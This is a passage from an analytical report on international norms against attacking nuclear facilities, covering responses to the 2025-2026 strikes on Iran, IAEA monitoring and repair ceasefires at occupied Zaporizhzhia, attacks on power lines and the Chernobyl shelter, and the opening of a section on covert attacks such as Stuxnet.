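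The Council's failure to act is weak evidence of what its members thought, because the United States has a veto. No state has a veto on the IAEA Board, so the Board's failure to act is stronger evidence that Iran lacked support.

Grossi was clearer, though he criticised the attacks without condemning the attackers. He told an emergency meeting of the Board on 2 March 2026 that armed attacks on nuclear facilities "should never take place", according to Kyiv Post's *Iran Says Natanz Nuclear Site Hit in US-Israeli Strikes*. The EEAS's *EU Statement at the General Debate of the 69th Regular Session* (2025) was vaguer, saying only that the European Union was "concerned over the potential implications" of attacks on peaceful facilities.

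In September 2025, Iran, Russia, China and several other states also proposed a resolution to the General Conference. It "strongly condemned" the June attacks and reaffirmed that all states must refrain from attacking peaceful nuclear facilities. Western diplomats said that the United States lobbied heavily against the text and that it raised the possibility of cutting its funding for the agency if the conference adopted the resolution and the agency moved to curtail Israel's rights. At the last minute, Iran deferred the draft to the next year's conference.

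Solomon said that members would have "overwhelmingly defeated" the resolution. But a heavy defeat would have embarrassed Iran, so the United States would have had little reason to threaten the agency's budget if it had been sure of that outcome. It probably feared that the resolution might pass, or that its allies would have to choose publicly between supporting the United States and defending the principle.

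The General Conference of September 2026 appears not to have voted on the draft either. Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) lists an Iranian statement on attacks and a joint statement by 15 states, both dated 17 September, but no vote or adopted text. The 15 states were fewer than a tenth of the agency's members. They included Brazil and South Africa, which are not close allies of Iran, as well as Iraq, which had bombed Bushehr in the 1980s, and Russia, which was occupying a Ukrainian nuclear plant.

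### The review conference of May 2026

Members of the Nonproliferation Treaty met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty. They failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row, and Iran was a major reason.

An early draft discussed Iran's breach of safeguards and the attacks on its facilities at length. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final draft replaced all of this with a short paragraph, including the line that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The text still singled out Iran but no longer contained criticism of its attackers.

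According to diplomats cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on keeping the line about Iran. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, saw that there was no consensus and never put the document to members for adoption. He said more than one section had caused difficulties, so the dispute over Iran may not have been the only obstacle.

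Earlier drafts cited the IAEA's principles for protecting the Zaporizhzhia plant, but Viet removed that paragraph too, apparently because Russia objected. The final draft kept general language about attacks and threats against peaceful nuclear facilities. The American delegate said his government had been prepared to accept this draft, and Russia's delegate regretted that members never had the chance to adopt it.

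The United States had recently bombed nuclear sites and Russia was occupying one, yet both seemed willing to endorse a general statement about attacks as long as it did not mention their own actions. A principle that governments accept only in general terms can still be useful, because critics can cite it against them, but it did little to protect Iran.

### What happened to inspections

Israel and the United States destroyed much of Iran's enrichment equipment, but the IAEA also lost track of the uranium that the equipment had produced. The main steps were as follows:

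- **After the June 2025 attacks:** Iran's parliament voted unanimously to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, which it considered complicit.
- **9 September 2025:** Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. The minister said that for the time being inspectors could visit only Bushehr, which was replacing its fuel.
- **November 2025:** The Board demanded access and information by 19 votes to 3, with 12 abstentions. Iran responded by ending the Cairo agreement, as described in NIAC's *Iran Formally Ends Cairo Agreement After IAEA Resolution Presses Iran for Transparency*.
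- **10 June 2026:** The Board repeated its demand by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. Najafi replied that Iran had opened "all unaffected facilities".
- **1 September 2026:** Grossi reported that the agency could not verify the status of the sites it had been unable to visit. Since the June meeting it had not had access to any Iranian nuclear facility, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany.
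- **9 September 2026:** The Board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions.

Russia, China and Niger voted against the referral. Xinhua's *伊朗批评国际原子能机构理事会通过的伊核决议* (2026) lists Brazil, South Africa, India, Egypt and Thailand among those that abstained. The Security Council is unlikely to punish Iran because Russia and China can veto any action.

The IAEA cut off technical assistance to Israel after the raid on Osirak, but this time its only formal action was against Iran, the country under attack. The four Western governments that proposed the referral argued that the statute required the Board to report the breach it had found in June 2025, and that the Board had already delayed for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate.

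Iran and China blame the strikes for the loss of inspections. Najafi said Iran could not provide access to bombed sites during continuing attacks, and noted that the agency had itself withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. He cited articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties on obligations that have become impossible to perform and on fundamental changes of circumstances.

His argument reasonably explains why inspectors could not enter a ruined building that someone might bomb again. It is a weaker excuse for refusing to provide a written account of the surviving uranium, although Iran may fear that such an account would help a future attacker. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, also said in September 2026 that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).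 This suggests that Iran was using access partly as a bargaining chip, though an agreement might also make the sites safe to visit.

The attacks did not cause Iran's original breach, which concerned questions the IAEA had been asking for more than six years, but they almost certainly caused most of the later loss of access. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the 60 percent enriched uranium remain at one site, and it does not know how much of the rest survived. This strongly supports the argument that bombing inspected sites damages safeguards. The attacks would also make it harder to persuade a government to open its AI facilities to inspectors in return for a promise that nobody will attack them.

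### Is the norm dead, or was it always narrow?

The strikes do not seem to have destroyed the norm completely. If they had, the United States would have had no reason to threaten the IAEA's budget over a non-binding resolution. Israel and the United States also still felt obliged to explain why Iran was a special case. The best evidence that the norm is dead is that the attackers faced no formal penalty and attacked again eight months later. Hendrix fears that nuclear infrastructure is becoming "just another category of military target".

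One could argue that the strikes on Iran did not break the norm because it never covered suspected weapons programmes. The silence after Israel's strike on al-Kibar in Syria fits this view, as does the long American refusal to support a general ban. However, Israel also called Osirak part of a weapons programme, and the whole Security Council still condemned that attack. The IAEA's finding that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations could explain the difference, if inspection protects a country only while the inspectors are satisfied. But the IAEA General Conference's Resolution 533 refers to attacks on safeguarded facilities without making an exception for a country in breach.

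Attackers have avoided operating power reactors. Bushehr's reactor came through two wars undamaged while bombs wrecked the enrichment plants. Even without a norm, an attacker would have had practical reasons to spare it, since a release could have contaminated the Gulf states and a strike could have killed the plant's Russian staff. Bushehr's survival may therefore be weak evidence for the more hopeful view that the norm still protects operating reactors, where it matters most.

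The evidence so far best fits a narrow norm that discourages attacks on working power reactors. Such a norm gives little protection to an enrichment plant when the attacker is powerful and the IAEA is already in dispute with the plant's owner.

It is hard to know how much of this is due to the power of the United States. If a country with no veto and no powerful ally attacked a suspected weapons plant and the Security Council condemned it, American power would be the more likely explanation for the Council's silence over Iran. An attack on an inspected site in a country that the IAEA had found fully compliant would test whether Iran's breach made the difference. If governments ignored that attack too, it would be much harder to argue that the norm was merely narrow.

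Military records could show whether planners spared Bushehr because they thought an attack would be wrong or illegal, or only because they feared the fallout. A General Conference vote on a text that named no attacker would be easier to arrange, and would show how many governments support the principle when they do not have to take sides between Iran and the United States.

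## What have monitors and international principles achieved at the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant?

International monitors at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant have given outsiders a partly independent account of events there and helped arrange repairs to its power lines, but they have not stopped the attacks. Drones have hit a reactor building and an IAEA vehicle, and in 2026 they killed several people who run the plant. The norm against attacking power reactors ought to be strong here, because Article 56 binds both Russia and Ukraine and a radioactive release could contaminate either country.

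### Why occupation is a different problem

Russian forces seized the plant on 4 March 2022, eight days into the invasion. The fighting started a fire in a training building, but no radioactive material escaped. Ukrainian employees kept working under Russian control, though their numbers were "significantly reduced", according to UN News' *IAEA chief outlines five principles to avert nuclear ‘catastrophe’ in Ukraine* (2023).

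The plant's six reactors entered service between 1985 and 1996 and could together produce 5.7 gigawatts. World Nuclear News reported in November 2026 that all six were in cold shutdown, which means the operators have stopped the chain reaction and brought the cooling water below boiling point. The fuel gives off less heat over time, so the staff would now have longer to react if cooling failed.

Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites to destroy them, but an occupying army usually wants the plant to survive, and the danger comes from how it runs the plant. Tired employees may have to take orders from soldiers, and spare parts may not arrive. The occupier can also use the reactors to shield its troops, which may tempt the plant's owner to fire at them.

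Article 56 restricts attacks and requires the side in control to try to keep military objectives away, but it doesn't cover how an army should treat a captured plant's staff or when it must give the plant back. Unlike a bombing raid, an occupation can last for years, which leaves time to send observers.

### The seven pillars

In March 2022 Grossi set out seven conditions that any nuclear site needs in wartime. Mayhew notes that he based them on guidance the agency had already developed with its members. In summary:

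1. Reactors, fuel pools and waste stores must stay physically intact.
2. Safety and security equipment must work at all times.
3. Staff must be able to do their jobs and make decisions without undue pressure.
4. The site must have a secure supply of off-site power.
5. Supplies and transport must reach the site without interruption.
6. Radiation monitoring and emergency arrangements must work, on the site and around it.
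7. The site must have reliable communications with the regulator and others.

The pillars describe what a plant needs but do not specify who must provide it, so each side could cite them against the other. At the Security Council in May 2023, Britain accused Russia of violating all seven. Russia promised to protect the plant in a way that would stop Ukraine and its allies from violating the pillars.

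### The five principles

Grossi first tried to negotiate a safety zone around Zaporizhzhia, an idea he announced after visiting in September 2022. It failed, and Russia blamed Ukraine for refusing to promise not to shell the plant. On 30 May 2023 he brought the Security Council something more modest, which he called "the bare minimum", according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi says Zaporizhzhia principles 'step in right direction'*. He asked both sides to observe five principles:

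1. Nobody should attack the plant or launch an attack from it. The ban applies especially to attacks on the reactors, spent fuel storage, other critical infrastructure and staff.
2. Nobody should use the plant as a store or base for heavy weapons, or for troops who could attack from it. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA chief unveils vital guidelines to prevent nuclear accident at Zaporizhia NPP* lists rocket launchers, artillery, munitions and tanks as examples of such weapons.
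3. Nobody should put the plant's off-site power at risk, and all efforts should go into keeping it available and secure.
4. Everything essential to the plant's safe operation should be protected from attack and sabotage.
5. Nobody should do anything that undermines the other four principles.

These principles are instructions to soldiers, so violations are easier to identify. They also go beyond Article 56 in places. The article doesn't mention staff or power lines, and it permits an attack on a plant in rare cases, whereas the first principle has no exceptions. The second principle allows armed guards, as Article 56 does.

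However, neither Russia nor Ukraine signed the principles. Grossi had consulted both governments and asked the Council for "unambiguous" support. Many members praised his proposal, but the Council did not vote on it. The principles are therefore a public request from the head of an agency that cannot give orders to either army.

The United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, International Atomic Energy Agency Director Outlines Five Principles* records how Russia and Ukraine replied. Russia's ambassador said the proposals matched measures his country had "been implementing for a long time". RFE/RL pointed out that this was not an explicit commitment to follow them. Ukraine's ambassador wanted to add full demilitarization and an end to the occupation to the proposals, and doubted that Russia would keep any promise.

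Ukraine reasonably objected that an army could obey all five principles and still hold a power plant that belongs to another country. But Russia would not have accepted a text that required it to leave, and Grossi was trying to prevent an accident while the occupation lasted. Brazil suggested that each side separately confirm to the IAEA that it intended to comply, so that the two would not have to sign anything together. Critics could then have cited those promises, as they could cite Israel's promise of 1985.

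### How the monitors work

The IAEA has kept a small team of its own nuclear safety and security specialists at the plant since 1 September 2022. They have no enforcement powers. A new team takes over roughly every month. The eighth was in place by May 2023, and the 26th arrived in December 2024, according to the IAEA's *Update 265* (2024). The early teams crossed the front line to reach the plant, but in March 2025 one travelled through Russian-held territory for the first time, and Ukraine protested. Since January 2023 the agency has also stationed experts at Ukraine's other main nuclear sites.

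The monitors inspect equipment, talk to the plant's managers and look at damage. The agency publishes their findings in frequent online updates and longer reports. By May 2023 it had issued more than 160 updates and four reports. Grossi promised the Security Council that he would also publicly report any violation of the five principles.

Russia controls what the monitors can see. In the summer of 2023 Ukraine said that Russian troops had put objects resembling explosives on the roofs of two reactor buildings. The monitors asked repeatedly to inspect the roofs, got permission in early August and found no mines or explosives. Their visit ended the rumour, but because of the delay they could not rule out that something had been removed beforehand. Russia has also kept them out of parts of the turbine halls for long periods.

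The IAEA's monitors often learn of an attack from the plant's Russian management. In May 2026 the managers said that a drone had hit the laboratory that monitors radiation around the plant. The IAEA team visited the next day and confirmed damage to the laboratory's weather instruments, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Says Drone Damaged Equipment at Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant in Ukraine*. On another occasion, guides took monitors to two damaged places in Enerhodar, where most of the staff live. The IAEA's *Update 305* says that the monitors saw debris and broken windows but could not immediately confirm the cause or exact time of the damage.

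### Attacks since the principles

The most serious incidents reported since May 2023 include the following:

- **April 2024:** Drones damaged the containment structure of one of the reactors. Mayhew says that no radioactivity escaped.
- **10 December 2024:** A drone badly damaged an IAEA vehicle on the road to the plant during a change of teams, without hurting anyone. Reuters' *Drone hits IAEA vehicle on road to Russian-held Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2024) quotes President Zelensky calling it a deliberate Russian attack. A statement from Russia's defence ministry did not mention it.
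- **15 July 2026:** A drone killed the plant's chief engineer, Alexander Yakovlev, and his driver, according to Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom.
- **18 August 2026:** A drone exploded at a bus stop that staff use. The plant's director told the monitors that one person had died and three had serious injuries, among 16 casualties in all, as reported in Xinhua's *IAEA condemns attack targeting Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant staff* (2026).
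- **29 October 2026:** A drone killed a welder from the plant's repair workshop, according to the Ukrainian news site ForUA (2026).
- **9 November 2026:** Drones killed a plant electrician on his way to work and an employee of a nearby thermal power station.

The death toll is uncertain. The Russian state broadcaster Vesti (2026) says the Russian-run plant counted 12 staff deaths between April and late October, and that a drone killed another employee on 3 November. Katola (2026), in *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work*, found three deaths since 29 October in the IAEA's record, one of them based only on statements by Russian officials.

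These killings also make the plant more dangerous, even when no reactor is hit, because frightened people make mistakes and an occupied plant cannot easily replace experienced engineers. Attacks on a town may cause less alarm abroad than a hit on a reactor dome, although the first principle treats attacks on staff as equally unacceptable.

### Why the IAEA names no attacker

The IAEA condemned many of these attacks but has long had a policy of not saying who carried them out. Grossi explained in 2024 that the agency would need "indisputable evidence" of where a weapon had come from, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026). In November 2026 he added that the agency would not blame anyone based on the two sides' own statements, according to the Russian news site Lenta (2026).

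It is difficult to establish who carried out an attack. Debris can show what kind of drone exploded without showing who launched it, and monitors usually arrive late, escorted by people with a stake in their findings. Rosatom blames Ukraine for the deaths of November 2026. That is plausible, since Russia has little obvious reason to kill workers at a plant it wants to keep, but no independent body has confirmed it.

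Russia has complained most openly about the policy. In 2023 its ambassador asked the IAEA's staff to "openly condemn" Ukraine. Mikhail Ulyanov, its envoy in Vienna, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that Grossi had begun to speak more clearly against shelling the plant but still refused to name Ukraine as responsible.

Russia's motives for complaining are obvious, but the complaint has some merit. Stigma works by making an attacker justify itself. After the bus-stop bombing, Grossi called on "the military commanders responsible" to stop, but he named no country, so no government had to answer. Russia's defence ministry could ignore the damaged IAEA vehicle just as easily. Blaming nobody also lets the attacker's allies condemn the attack without criticising the country responsible.

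The main argument for the policy is that naming an attacker could end the mission, because Russia controls the plant and could refuse to let the next team in. The IAEA also needs both armies to hold their fire while engineers repair the power lines. According to Vesti, Grossi has acknowledged that the policy has political as well as technical reasons. Keeping access to the plant is probably one of them.

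Grossi's policy of not assigning blame seems right when the evidence is weak. A disputed accusation could cost the IAEA its place at the plant, and the accused government would deny it. The policy is harder to defend when the monitors find good evidence, because saying nothing then protects whoever is responsible. One solution would be for one body to collect the evidence and another to assign blame. The international chemical weapons watchdog did something like this in 2018, when its members voted to create a separate team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. For Zaporizhzhia, the IAEA could publish photographs, drone fragments and flight directions, and leave governments or a separate panel to draw conclusions. Russia might still be annoyed enough to restrict the monitors further, but this would be less provocative than an accusation from Grossi.

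### Votes against the occupation

Governments have found it much easier to condemn the occupation than any particular drone strike, because nobody disputes who occupies the plant. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 99 to 9, with 60 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw from the plant and return it to Ukraine's control. In 2025 the IAEA General Conference called for the immediate withdrawal of all unauthorized military and other personnel, with 62 votes in favour, according to Ukrinform's *IAEA adopts resolution calling on Russia to withdraw from Zaporizhzhia NPP*. The conference also reaffirmed the monitors' mandate.

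The IAEA has passed several resolutions of this kind, though Russia has obeyed none of them. By contrast, neither the IAEA nor the Security Council condemned the bombing of Iran. The type of site may explain some of the difference, since Zaporizhzhia is a civilian power plant and nobody suspects that it makes material for bombs. Diplomatic support probably explains more, because the United States and most European governments backed Ukraine, and Russia has no veto in the General Assembly or the General Conference.

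The votes are also a poor measure of support for the non-attack norm. A government that votes for Russia's withdrawal may be objecting mainly to the invasion, and one that abstains may want to stay out of the war. The roughly two-thirds of IAEA members that did not vote for the 2025 resolution may still oppose attacks on reactors.

Reuters notes that Russia and Ukraine routinely accuse each other of endangering nuclear safety. Russia says it protects the plant and Ukraine shells it. Ukraine says Russia has made the plant part of its military strategy and only a Russian withdrawal can make it safe. These accusations are some evidence that the norm survives, because both governments evidently think being caught attacking a nuclear plant would damage them. But if nobody can prove who attacked, the norm may lead attackers to deny their actions without doing much to restrain them.

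### What changed because of the monitors

The monitors' clearest achievement is to give other governments reports from people who can check whether the pumps are running, how much diesel is left and whether a building is damaged. Without the monitors, those governments would have to choose between Russian and Ukrainian accounts, with some help from satellite images. The IAEA has also used its contacts with both armies to arrange eight local ceasefires for repairs to the power lines, which the plant's operators probably could not have arranged themselves.

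There is no good evidence that the monitors or the principles have reduced the number of attacks. Drones struck the reactor building more than a year and a half after the mission arrived, and the staff deaths of late 2026 came more than three years after Grossi presented the five principles. The plant had lost all off-site power seven times when he presented them, and has lost it 21 times since. The situation might have been worse without the monitors, since a commander may hesitate to shell a building with foreign inspectors inside, but nobody can show how often that has happened.

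The monitors also deserve little credit for the absence of a radiological release. Russia wants to keep the plant, both countries would suffer from an accident, and the reactors have been shut down long enough that their fuel needs far less cooling than in 2022.

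## Are the power lines and protective structures of nuclear sites off limits too?

Power lines and protective structures have much less protection than reactors. Article 56 restricts attacks on a nuclear power plant and on military objectives near it. But a plant's safety also depends on lines and substations that may be a hundred kilometres away, and an army can often argue that these are lawful targets. By late November 2026, Zaporizhzhia had lost all off-site power 28 times during the war. The IAEA has persuaded Russia and Ukraine to pause the fighting for repairs, but has not been able to keep the lines safe afterwards.

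### Why a shut-down reactor still needs electricity

After a reactor's chain reaction stops, radioactive atoms in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat. Just after shutdown, a reactor the size of Zaporizhzhia's produces around 200 megawatts of this decay heat, enough to boil away more than 300 tonnes of water an hour. The heat fades quickly at first and then more slowly. *Hungary weighs breaking with Rosatom as nuclear plant build tests Russian influence*, from the environmental group Bellona, puts it at no more than 0.8 megawatts per reactor after three years of shutdown. That would boil away little more than a tonne of water an hour. Spent fuel in the pools brings the total for each unit to 2.5 megawatts at most.

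A loss of power could lead to an accident in these steps:

1. The plant loses its last external line, and diesel generators start automatically. Zaporizhzhia has 19, of which four were on standby and started in November 2026.
2. The generators run the pumps that cool the reactors and fuel pools. To save diesel, operators can switch some pumps off and let the water warm up for a while.
3. If the diesel runs out or the generators fail, the pumps stop. Batteries can keep instruments working for some hours but cannot replace the generators.
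4. The water heats up and eventually boils, and its level falls.
5. If nobody adds water, the fuel is exposed, overheats and releases radioactive material.

These steps can take hours or weeks, depending on how long ago the reactor stopped. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors had been running until about an hour before a tsunami knocked out their backup power, and fuel in one of them began to melt the same day. For Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainska Pravda's *Record blackout at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* (2025) cites a Greenpeace estimate that the fuel would take at least two weeks to overheat after a complete loss of power. *Power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant under pressure* (2026), by the Dutch nuclear regulator ANVS, estimates that it would take several weeks after the diesel ran out. The Arms Control Association's *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* reports that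 the operators have raised the water level in all six fuel pools to gain more time.

That time helps only if fuel and equipment can reach the plant. In late August 2026 Grossi warned that the plant could face a complete blackout within about ten days. World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators* (2026) reports that military activity had held up a diesel delivery since May, and that the plant's operators said shelling of the access roads kept them from restocking. By early September the plant had little more than a week's supply of diesel and was running its cooling pumps only intermittently.

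### Losing the grid

Ten power lines served Zaporizhzhia before the war. By the end of 2025 two remained, and the main one, a 750-kilovolt line called Dniprovska, has been out of service since 24 March 2026. The plant has since relied on a single 330-kilovolt backup line. It lost all power ten times in about three years, starting in August 2022. The tenth outage began in September 2025 and lasted a month, and 18 more followed in the 13 months after it ended. Russia and Ukraine blame each other for the damage.

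Repairing a line does not always restore the supply. Engineers fixed the Dniprovska line in mid-2026, but it could not carry power because a substation 100 kilometres from the plant had been out of service since May, according to World Nuclear News' *Substation damage delaying operation of repaired Zaporizhzhia power line*. Substations change voltage and control the flow of power, so losing one can disable several lines at once.

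Strikes on the grid also affect the three Ukrainian plants that still generate electricity. The IAEA's *Update 339* describes a cascade of failures in early 2026 after military activity against the grid. One reactor shut down automatically, others had to reduce power, and the Chernobyl site lost all off-site power for about an hour. In November 2026, President Zelensky said a Russian strike had targeted substations linking the Rivne and Khmelnytskyi plants to Kyiv and central Ukraine, according to *"Nuclear safety" warning as strikes cause Chernobyl power reductions* (Cook, 2026). That month, dips in the grid again started emergency generators at several facilities around Chernobyl.

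A long blackout would be more urgent at a working plant than at Zaporizhzhia, which gets most of the attention, because a working plant's fuel is much hotter. Chernobyl's old fuel gives off far less heat, so its use of generators matters mainly as a sign of how unstable the grid has become.

The grid around a nuclear plant has been a target outside Ukraine too. On 17 May 2026, a drone with a "significant explosive payload" damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant then needed diesel generators, according to the IAEA (2026). Nobody was hurt and radiation levels stayed normal. Grossi called it "a serious compromise of nuclear safety" and repeated to the IAEA Board that an attack on any facility is unacceptable. He evidently treated the electrical equipment as part of the nuclear plant. That makes sense for safety, but the law does not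 clearly protect such equipment when it is far from the site.

### The shelter at Chernobyl

A steel arch called the New Safe Confinement covers the Chernobyl reactor that exploded in 1986. Engineers designed it to last a century and slid it into place in 2016. It is meant to hold in radioactive dust while workers dismantle the unstable ruin inside.

On 14 February 2025 a drone carrying explosives blew a hole in the roof of the shelter over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor. Insulation between the roof's layers smouldered for about three weeks, and emergency crews had to cut hundreds of openings in the outer layer to put it out. Radiation levels outside did not rise. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

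IAEA experts concluded in December 2025 that the shelter had lost its main safety functions, including its ability to confine radioactive material, but found no permanent damage to the load-bearing structure or the monitoring systems. By then workers had made only limited, temporary repairs to the roof. The plan was to do more temporary work in 2026 and leave full restoration until after the war.

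It is doubtful whether Article 56 covers an attack like this one. Chernobyl has not generated electricity since 2000, so it may no longer count as a "nuclear electrical generating station". An attacker could also argue that a hole in the roof would not cause severe civilian losses. Ordinary law still prohibits a deliberate attack, since the shelter is a civilian object with no obvious military use. But a rule limited to attacks that may cause a disaster gives too little weight to the loss of a safety barrier, because the damaged roof could matter a great deal if the ruin underneath it collapses years from now.

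### How the repair ceasefires work

Between October 2025 and December 2026, the IAEA arranged nine local ceasefires to let engineers repair Zaporizhzhia's power connections. Each applied to a small area and did not stop the fighting elsewhere. While the agency was negotiating the first, diplomats described a plan for a zone with a 1.5-kilometre radius around one of the damaged lines, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Zaporizhia power restoration imminent*.

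Both armies promise not to attack the repair area. Soldiers or specialists clear any mines, and then technicians from each side work on their own side of the front while IAEA teams watch. Some of the repairs went as follows:

| Ceasefire | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First, October 2025 | Repairs on both sides of the front | Ended the month-long power loss |
| Third, December 2025 | Link to a nearby thermal power station | Finished in two days |
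| Fifth, early 2026 | Backup line | Power returned on 5 March |
| Sixth, from June 2026 | Main line, high above the Dnipro river | Line fixed but unusable |
| Seventh, September 2026 | Mine clearance and backup line | Expected to last about a week |
| Ninth, 5 December 2026 | Backup line | Power returned the same day |

The sixth ceasefire was the hardest to arrange because the river is the front line there, as the IAEA's *Update 346* explains. On its first day, some Russian soldiers were reportedly injured while clearing mines. Rosatom also said that Ukrainian drones had injured three of the plant's engineers, according to Xinhua's *IAEA chief calls for restraint, adherence to ceasefire near Zaporizhzhia* (2026). Ukraine said it remained committed to the ceasefire, and the repair eventually went ahead.

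The ninth local ceasefire at the Zaporizhzhia plant allowed repairs that ended its 28th power loss, which had lasted ten days. The ceasefire began at 6 a.m. Moscow time, and The New Voice of Ukraine's *Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant reconnects to Ukraine’s power grid* (2026) reports that the power line was working again less than thirteen hours later. A few days earlier, the plant had received 100 tonnes of diesel, reportedly its first delivery since March, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026).

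In the IAEA's *Update 335*, Grossi explains that both sides agree to these ceasefires because a nuclear accident "would be in no one's interest". Russia wants to keep the plant and Ukraine wants it back, so neither wants it ruined. Both sides also risk little by agreeing. A short pause in a small area is unlikely to change the course of the war, IAEA observers make cheating easier to detect, and nobody has to admit to having cut the line.

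But the agreements do not stop anyone from damaging the same line again. The plant lost its main line less than three weeks after the fifth ceasefire had restored the backup. The two sides also argue about what should happen after a repair. The Straits Times' *Brokered ceasefire comes into effect for repairs at Ukraine’s occupied nuclear plant* (2026) reports that Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, complained in September 2026 that Ukraine had failed to reconnect a line repaired in July. If he meant Dniprovska, the IAEA instead attributed the problem to the damaged substation.

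The ceasefires are good evidence that enemies can cooperate to prevent a nuclear accident, but much weaker evidence of a norm against attacking power lines. Both sides could think it acceptable to cut a line and still prefer to repair it before the backup generators run out of diesel.

### The Board's resolution of March 2026

Grossi calls for secure off-site power in both his seven pillars and his five principles. IAEA experts have also inspected the substations that matter most to Ukraine's nuclear plants, including ten during a mission in early 2026.

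In March 2026 the IAEA Board voted 20 to 4, with 10 abstentions, to adopt a resolution on Ukraine's energy infrastructure, according to *The IAEA Board of Governors adopted a resolution* (2026) from Energoatom, the company that runs Ukraine's nuclear plants. According to *International Atomic Energy Agency Board of Governors Adopts Resolution on Nuclear Safety* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Energy, the resolution states that attacks on the infrastructure supplying nuclear plants directly threaten nuclear safety. The resolution also supports further inspections and provides for regular reports.

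The resolution is useful because it treats a substation far from any reactor as a matter of nuclear safety. But the Board has no authority over how armies choose targets, and Russian strikes on the grid continued that autumn. The vote is also hard to interpret because some governments were probably taking a position on the war more than on substations, as with the votes on the occupation of Zaporizhzhia.

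### The law steers attackers towards the power line

An electricity grid usually serves both civilians and the armed forces, so parts of it can become military objectives. Russia says its strikes on Ukrainian energy are meant to harm Ukraine's war effort and to retaliate for Ukrainian operations. Harm to the war effort could be relevant to whether a particular substation is a lawful target, but retaliation is no defence, because Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects.

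A strike on a power grid can be unlawful even if an army uses the grid. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian figures, including the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu, over attacks on Ukraine's electricity system in 2022 and 2023. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that some targets were civilian and that, where a target might have been military, the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive.

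The law encourages an attacker to cut a nuclear plant's power line instead of hitting the reactor, but this is safer only if the plant has other connections to the grid. The line that carries electricity out of a working plant can also bring it in when the reactors stop, so destroying the last line may put the plant's cooling at risk.

The law is poorly suited to damage that builds up over many attacks. Destroying one of ten power lines barely reduces a plant's safety, and a commander could reasonably conclude that it would not cause a radioactive release. Other commanders could conclude the same about each of the next eight. Even after a strike cuts the last line, the plant still has its backup generators, so the attacker can argue that a disaster is unlikely. Good backup systems, which make a plant safer, also make attacks on its power supply easier to justify.

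Commanders do have to consider foreseeable harm, including indirect harm from the loss of power. A commander who knows that a substation feeds a plant's only remaining line, and that the plant is short of diesel, would struggle to justify attacking the substation. The IAEA publishes updates on plants' power lines and diesel supplies, so a commander could not easily claim not to have known.

### Protecting what a plant depends on

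A rule that protects only the reactor building may shift attacks to the nearest substation. A similar rule for data centers could have the same effect, because they need large amounts of power. Banning all attacks on the grid would solve this, but few armies would accept such a ban, and it would also encourage governments to connect military bases to protected lines.

A narrower rule could protect a short list of lines and substations for each plant. In Ukraine, the list could start with the ten substations that the IAEA inspected. Like the lists that India and Pakistan exchange, it would show an enemy which sites matter most. But Russia probably already knows where Ukraine's large substations are, so the added risk may be small.

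Another approach is to ban certain effects on a plant. The Geneva draft of 1990 defined an attack as including acts that "indirectly" damage a nuclear facility or disrupt its operation, which could cover cutting its power. States could make this more precise by promising never to leave a plant with fewer than two independent external power lines. That would address cumulative damage, because the last two lines would be off limits however little harm earlier strikes had done. This promise would be hard to enforce when nobody can prove who cut a line, as at Zaporizhzhia.

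A promise about repairs would probably be the easiest to obtain. Governments could agree in advance that the loss of a plant's last power line automatically starts a local ceasefire for repairs, and that monitored diesel deliveries can always get through. Russia and Ukraine have already agreed to nine such ceasefires, but each one needed new negotiations, which took months for the sixth. A standing agreement would avoid delays that could be dangerous for a plant with hot fuel.

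## Do the norms reach sabotage, assassination and cyberattack?

The rules written for nuclear sites barely address covert attacks. General international law prohibits most such attacks, but governments rarely condemn them. Between 2010 and 2021, attackers who never officially admitted responsibility damaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz with malicious software and explosives. Others killed five people whom Iran or foreign governments linked to its nuclear programme. Neither the UN Security Council nor the IAEA's governing bodies condemned any of these attacks.

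### Stuxnet

In June 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine). It targeted the centrifuges at Natanz, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to enrich it. *Cybersecurity of the civil nuclear sector* (Dias, Hakmeh and Messmer, 2024) describes how the worm got into the plant's control system and sped up the centrifuges until they were damaged. Operators meanwhile saw normal readings. Many people attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted it.

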